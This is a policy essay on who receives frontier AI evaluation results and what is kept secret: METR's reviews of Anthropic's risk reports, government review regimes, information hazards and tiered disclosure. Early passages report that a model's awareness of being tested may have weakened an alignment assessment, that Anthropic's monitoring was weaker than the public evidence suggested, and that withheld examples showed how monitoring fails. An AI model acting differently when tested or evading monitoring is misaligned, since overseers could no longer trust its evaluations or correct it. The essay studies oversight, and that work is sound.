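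In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it noted some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a body voting before release does not have.

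Checking can backfire if the developer controls what the checkers will see. *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014) models a party that knows the state and acts first, and a second party that acts later and can inspect what the first one did. Suppose a developer sets the safeguards for an internal trial, an agency then sets them for the release, and each cares about both decisions. The developer wants them milder by *b* than the agency does. If the agency relies on the developer's word, the trial safeguards are too mild by *b*. If the agency inspects them to judge how dangerous the model is, the developer makes them too mild by 2*b* to make the model look safer. The agency allows for this and sets the right safeguards for the release, but its loss from the trial rises from *b*² to 4*b*². When *b* is large enough, the agency does better to promise not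 to inspect the trial safeguards. It could avoid the problem by committing to inspect raw test results, which the developer can't adjust.

### What METR learned from the withheld evidence

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how these difficulties combine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company published it on 14 August and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The limitations Anthropic listed included that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might be aware of being tested more often, than it believed.

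Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on a fuller, internal version of the report that METR received. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

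A reader applying Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning would have expected the missing examples to be worse than the published ones. But Anthropic may have removed them because a description of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. Whatever the reason, a body voting on release with only the public version could have reached the same verdict as METR while trusting the monitoring too much, and might then have approved a more capable successor on the same grounds. The full version would have shown it that the case for the successor needed new support.

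Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The veto still weakens the evidence and raises the doubt in Dye's argument, because if Anthropic had used it, readers might never have known about the review.

METR had better terms for two assessments it published on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed which important pieces of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier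 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, had said that the redactions did not matter to its conclusions except where noted. Statements like these still can't be verified, but they come from someone other than the party that chose the redactions.

In the second November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one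 of the private indicators.

A reader as sceptical as the theory recommends would have assumed the most worrying figure the public sentence allowed, just under two, and would have been almost exactly right about the estimate. But they would not have known that Anthropic itself thought two might be too low.

Anthropic said that it had redacted the evidence in METR's assessment of research speed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a weak reason to withhold it from an agency or auditor that is bound to secrecy. If every approving body had a right to the unredacted version, a developer that still removed something would have a much harder time giving an innocent explanation, and the bodies could infer that the missing evidence was unfavorable. They might still disagree about the evidence they did see.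 METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Three bodies with identical files would still need somebody's opinion of what the files meant, and that opinion would be cheap talk because they could not verify it.

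## Who receives evaluation results today, and what is kept secret

In the examples so far, the board, the agency and the auditor each had a veto, and the evaluator chose only how to brief them. Real arrangements also differ in who tests the model, who can stop its release, who sees the results, and whether each recipient knows what the others have seen.

### Inside the company

Developers test their own models and usually decide on their own releases. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". If they chose to go ahead, they first had to send the capability report they had used to the board and to a trust that elects some of its directors. The report was close to a public message,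 since all its readers could know they had the same document. But the board and the trust received it together with the decision and were not asked for their consent.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) gives boards a larger role. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed on 29 September to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all the others. The committee can compare these reports, so an internal team that plays down a failure risks being contradicted by the auditor.

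The accord's four layers include no report to any regulator and no veto for the auditor, and they create no legal requirements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would be an approving body only if it had the power to refuse a release.

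In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on 31 December might have little to tell the committee a month later, and the company, which chose and pays the auditor, could release a model in the meantime.

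### The American government's review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

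Under the order, the agencies test and advise but cannot refuse a release. In practice the government has gone further. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives more detail. In mid-June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. 高 also cites Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst, who considers the system voluntary in name only because a company cannot refuse once the White House sees a model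 as a security risk.

The government therefore has something close to a veto, though it comes from export controls and political pressure rather than the testing order. It also works only while the developer controls the model. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded its files. Consent before release matters most for open-weight models, but the government's vetting plan exempts them, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

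The order called for a separate framework document, which the White House finished in August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. According to Fortune (2026), the White House planned to show the details only to selected companies that might take part. It had still not published them on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) covered the delay.

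Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition had a clear definition. Companies should submit a model as close as possible to the version they plan to launch. This rule is sensible because an approving body would learn little about the final version's safeguards from a report on an early one. Officials from several parts of the administration will run the review in high-security environments with detailed records of who had access to the model.

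The executive order doesn't specify whether these officials would all read the same assessment or each get a separate briefing. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government could withhold one from the company whose board has to decide on the release. The board would then have to decide without being able to ask what the others found. A record of access could help if it covered reports as well as models and if every official could read it, because each would then know what the others had received.

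The Commerce Department also has a testing centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for the department's standards institute to have access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reports of this kind are private messages in the theory's sense, because Commerce officials can't be sure that the White House heard what they heard.

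One reasonable argument for keeping the threshold secret is that a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. Secrecy might also make an evaluator more cautious. In Li and Xu's model, an evaluator that doesn't know an agency's limit may choose a lower pass mark to be sure of satisfying it. These are reasons to hide the threshold from developers and evaluators, but they don't explain why other approving bodies shouldn't know it, or why the White House should hide the unclassified procedure around it.

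### Britain's early access

AISI tests models before release because developers agree to let it. It can warn the developer and the British government about what it finds, but it cannot refuse a release. It also publishes some results, including success rates, times and costs, as it did for the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. A board or a foreign regulator can learn a good deal about the model from a median cost of $168, but that figure would be of little help to an attacker trying to repeat the break-in.

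*White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining that access was at first limited to American organisations. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

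The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The episode still matters to a body that relies on AISI, because it showed how easily AISI can lose access. Something similar had happened in June, when American officials saw "zero chance" of a British exemption from the restrictions on Anthropic's most advanced models (Koopman, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, 2026).

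Testing in sequence also leaves less time for the second reviewer. If a developer plans to launch in 35 days and the American review takes 30, Britain has five days left. AISI spent only four days on a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so five could be enough to run a test it had already built, but not to design a new one, since Zero Energy took five months. Unless the American government shares its assessment, the British government has to start from nothing. The two governments could then reach different conclusions about the same model without knowing whether they disagreed about the evidence or had seen different parts of it.

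### Europe and the American states

The European Union comes closer to giving a regulator the same report that the company's own leadership uses. Developers that sign the safety chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) write a report on each of their riskiest models before putting the model on the market, and give the report to the European Commission's AI Office. It covers the risk assessment and safeguards, and includes any available reports from independent evaluators, subject to confidentiality obligations. Developers must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public gets a summary if the risks call for one.

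Developers do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but under the EU's AI Act the Commission can later require them to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power applies in only one market and, like an export-control order, is weak once the model's files are in circulation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. The state also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally,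 and reports of serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days to report incidents. Of the three states, only Illinois, which has a similar law, also requires annual independent audits. None of the three laws requires a state official to approve a release.

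| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who sees the results | Do readers know what others saw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Developer and invited outsiders | Chief executive and board | Company leaders | Not guaranteed |
| White House accord | Developer and its auditor | Developer | Independent board committee | The committee does |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Developer; in practice also the government | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" | No public rule |
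| AISI | AISI | Developer | AISI and developer; later, in part, the public | Only for the published part |
| EU code and AI Act | Developer and outside evaluators | Developer; the Commission afterwards | AI Office; the public gets a summary | Only for the published part |
| State laws | Developer; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Developer | Public and state, in part | Only for the published part |

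Company leaders and boards are therefore the only ones who regularly hold a veto before a release. AISI, the NSA's testers and the accord's auditors only advise. The Commerce Department and the European Commission can each decide on their own to stop a model, but companies don't have to ask either one before releasing it.

Which theory fits depends on where an order applies. A Commission order would end the developer's European sales but not its sales elsewhere, so the Commission's approval has value whatever other bodies decide, and the two-audience models apply. In those models, private reports can serve the evaluator better than a public one. An American order that takes a model offline everywhere works more like a veto under joint sign-off. A government that wanted the protection of a joint veto would have to create one by law, and the same law could set who receives which results.

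### Findings too dangerous to publish

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities produce such information. To prove that a model can break into a system, an evaluator needs a working exploit, which a criminal who reads the report could also use. The exploit stays dangerous until the software's maker fixes the flaw and users install the fix.

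Biological findings can stay dangerous for much longer. If an evaluator records how a model helped a novice past a difficult step in growing a pathogen, the transcript is a set of instructions, and a software update can't protect people from the pathogen. A list of methods that didn't work can also help the next person, who can skip them.

Merely knowing that a weakness exists can help an attacker, because it shows that the search is worth the effort. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in December 2026. They announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, did not name the algorithms, and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate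 threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards. Both companies moved their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

Withholding the methods was surely right. Replacing cryptography takes years, because it is built into browsers, bank cards, routers and machines that nobody has updated since installing them. An attacker needs only one system that still uses the old cryptography. If the companies had published a method the day they found it, every attacker would have had it years before defenders could finish replacing the cryptography.

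The vague announcement also caused problems. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people had to guess which systems were at risk until the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. According to The Jerusalem Post, the White House said that its AI task force and the companies had repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot check that assessment while the methods stay secret.

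### One secret report for several readers

A body asked to approve one of those unreleased models would need much more information than the public statement contains. It would want to know which algorithms are affected, how much computing power an attack takes, and whether an ordinary user could get the model to carry one out despite the safeguards. These facts are hazardous, but the decision depends on them, so somebody has to share them with the approving bodies.

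Once all of them need the facts, secrecy gives no reason to brief them separately. Suppose each of three bodies has a 2% chance of leaking what it reads, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

and it is the same whether the three read one shared report or three separate ones with the same dangerous details. The shared report adds only the knowledge that the others have read it too, which is worth nothing to an attacker. What raises the risk is the number of readers, and with publication that number has no limit.

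If the auditor doesn't need the details of the exploit, the evaluator may have good reason to withhold them, since doing so would cut the chance of a leak to 4%. That doesn't justify giving the auditor a different account. The evaluator can give all three bodies the same findings and conclusions, and put the exploit itself in an annex for the agency and the board's cleared delegate. It can tell the auditor that the annex exists, what kind of material it contains and who has read it, so that the auditor can decide whether it is willing to vote on that basis. If it isn't, someone has to get clearance for a member of its staff or appoint an auditor who already has it.

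An evaluator could use a private annex to reassure the agency in terms that the board would object to. The safest material for an annex is therefore evidence that the reader can check, such as code and logs. Opinions, such as "the safeguards are adequate", can safely go in the part that everyone reads.

Hidden marks in otherwise identical copies can make a leak traceable, so tracing doesn't require separate briefings with small differences between them. A stronger security objection to public reporting is that every extra copy is a target. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. One solution is to keep a single copy in a guarded room and have the bodies read it there together. This is probably the most secure way to inform three bodies, and it is also a public message, because they all see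 the same report together.

Governments already share secrets of this kind. The US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptography findings, and the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency could therefore judge the findings without anyone publishing them, but it depended on the US for its briefing. If a release had required British consent, Britain would have needed some assurance that the US had shared everything.

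### What publication adds

If an evaluator persuades every approving body with the same faulty test, giving them all the same report won't expose the fault. Publishing the report lets other researchers look for it. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA's role on these grounds, arguing that no outsider with the right expertise can catch errors in the agency's classified assessments. An outside check doesn't have to be public, but reviewers chosen by neither the evaluator nor the approving bodies are more likely to ask a question that none of them thought of.

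Publication also puts pressure on the bodies. Suppose an agency should approve a model only if its danger *x* is below 0.3, but it gains an extra 0.2 from the developer's goodwill, so it approves anything below 0.5. If the report is public, and criticism for approving a model with a danger above 0.3 reduces the agency's gain by 0.2, its gain from approving such a model falls from 0.5 − *x* to 0.3 − *x*, which is negative. The agency then approves only models below 0.3. If the report were private, the agency could still approve models above that limit as a favor to the developer, without anyone else seeing.

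People outside government make a similar case about the rules. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, argues that Congress needs the full framework while it writes laws on frontier AI, and that the public must be able to oversee how the government reviews models. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, wants the work to move to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". According to 高, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it uses to assess models and challenged the basis for its restrictions on Anthropic. The senators could not judge those restrictions without knowing what the government was looking for or what it had found.

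Meeting these requests would not require anyone to publish an exploit. Information hazards are a strong reason to keep evaluation methods secret, but a weak reason to keep review procedures secret. A government can classify the tests and still publish who must see a report, how long a review may last and what happens after a bad result.

### What publication costs

Pressure can make a body too strict. If the public objects to any danger above 0.1 and its criticism lowers the agency's payoff by 0.4, the agency refuses models with danger between 0.1 and 0.3 that it should approve. Critics usually see the harm from a release more clearly than the loss from a refusal, so this error seems at least as likely as the other.

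Publication may also change what the evaluator writes. Investors, customers and journalists do not vote on the release, but each makes a separate decision after reading the report, so Farrell and Gibbons's two-audience model applies to them even when all the bodies must approve the release. An evaluator that would tell the bodies the truth in private may publicly call a dangerous model safe to avoid alarming investors, and the bodies then lose a report they could have trusted.

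Publication can also make an evaluator more honest. The approving bodies would ignore a private report from an evaluator that wants every model released. But if publishing a warning would win that evaluator enough work from insurers to make up for a lost release, it has a reason to be honest with everyone. Whether publication makes an evaluator more candid depends on who else reads the report and what the evaluator wants from them. An evaluator that relies on developers for work is more likely to become less candid when it publishes.

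A developer that admits testers voluntarily may admit fewer if it expects the worst findings to become public. AISI and the American review both depend on voluntary access, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary design leaves a gap if major developers decline to take part. Confidentiality helps secure access. This may be the best practical argument for it, though a legal duty to admit evaluators would weaken that argument considerably.

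### Tiered disclosure

Most proposals fall between full secrecy and full publication. Under tiered disclosure, different groups get different amounts of the same report, depending on what they need to do with it. Cleared staff of the approving bodies might read everything, including the exploit or the laboratory transcript. All voting members would get the findings, the conclusions and a list of the annexes. People responsible for repairs would get the part they need, such as the flaw in their own software but not the technique the model used to find it. Everyone else would get a summary of what the evaluator tested, the main results and what the summary leaves out.

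Parts of this system exist already. The AI Office receives more information about evaluations than the European public does. Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury and other agencies to set up a cybersecurity clearinghouse that works with companies on a voluntary basis to find and confirm vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Operators of hospitals or power plants can then protect their systems without the government publishing how to attack them.

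Whoever decides who belongs in each tier holds valuable power. Under the order, trusted partners get early access to the most capable models, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that no established criteria govern how they are chosen. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does, while cleared federal agencies still make the final decision. Nolan reports that smaller companies fear the large firms included in briefings will shape the rules for everyone else.

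A tiered system also creates new chances to mislead, because whoever writes a summary can choose what to emphasize. It helps if each lower version is made only by deleting text from the one above it, so that anyone in a higher tier can compare the two and see what was removed. The agency could check the public summary against the full report, much as METR could tell readers whether Anthropic's redactions affected its findings. Readers in the higher tier also need permission to object, because an official who knows that a summary is misleading can't protect anyone if classification of the proof prevents them from saying so. A right to state publicly that a summary is misleading, without giving the reasons, would reveal very little to an attacker.

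Some findings can move to a less secret tier over time. A software flaw is usually safe to describe once nearly everyone has installed the patch, and the evaluator can agree on a date with the developer in advance, so that it doesn't need the developer's consent later. The cryptographic weaknesses will have to stay secret longer, because even after a bank has switched to a new standard, someone may have copies of its old encrypted messages and be able to read them once a method becomes public. It may never be safe to publish a recipe that makes a pathogen easier to grow, so outsiders will have to rely on the people who were allowed to see it.
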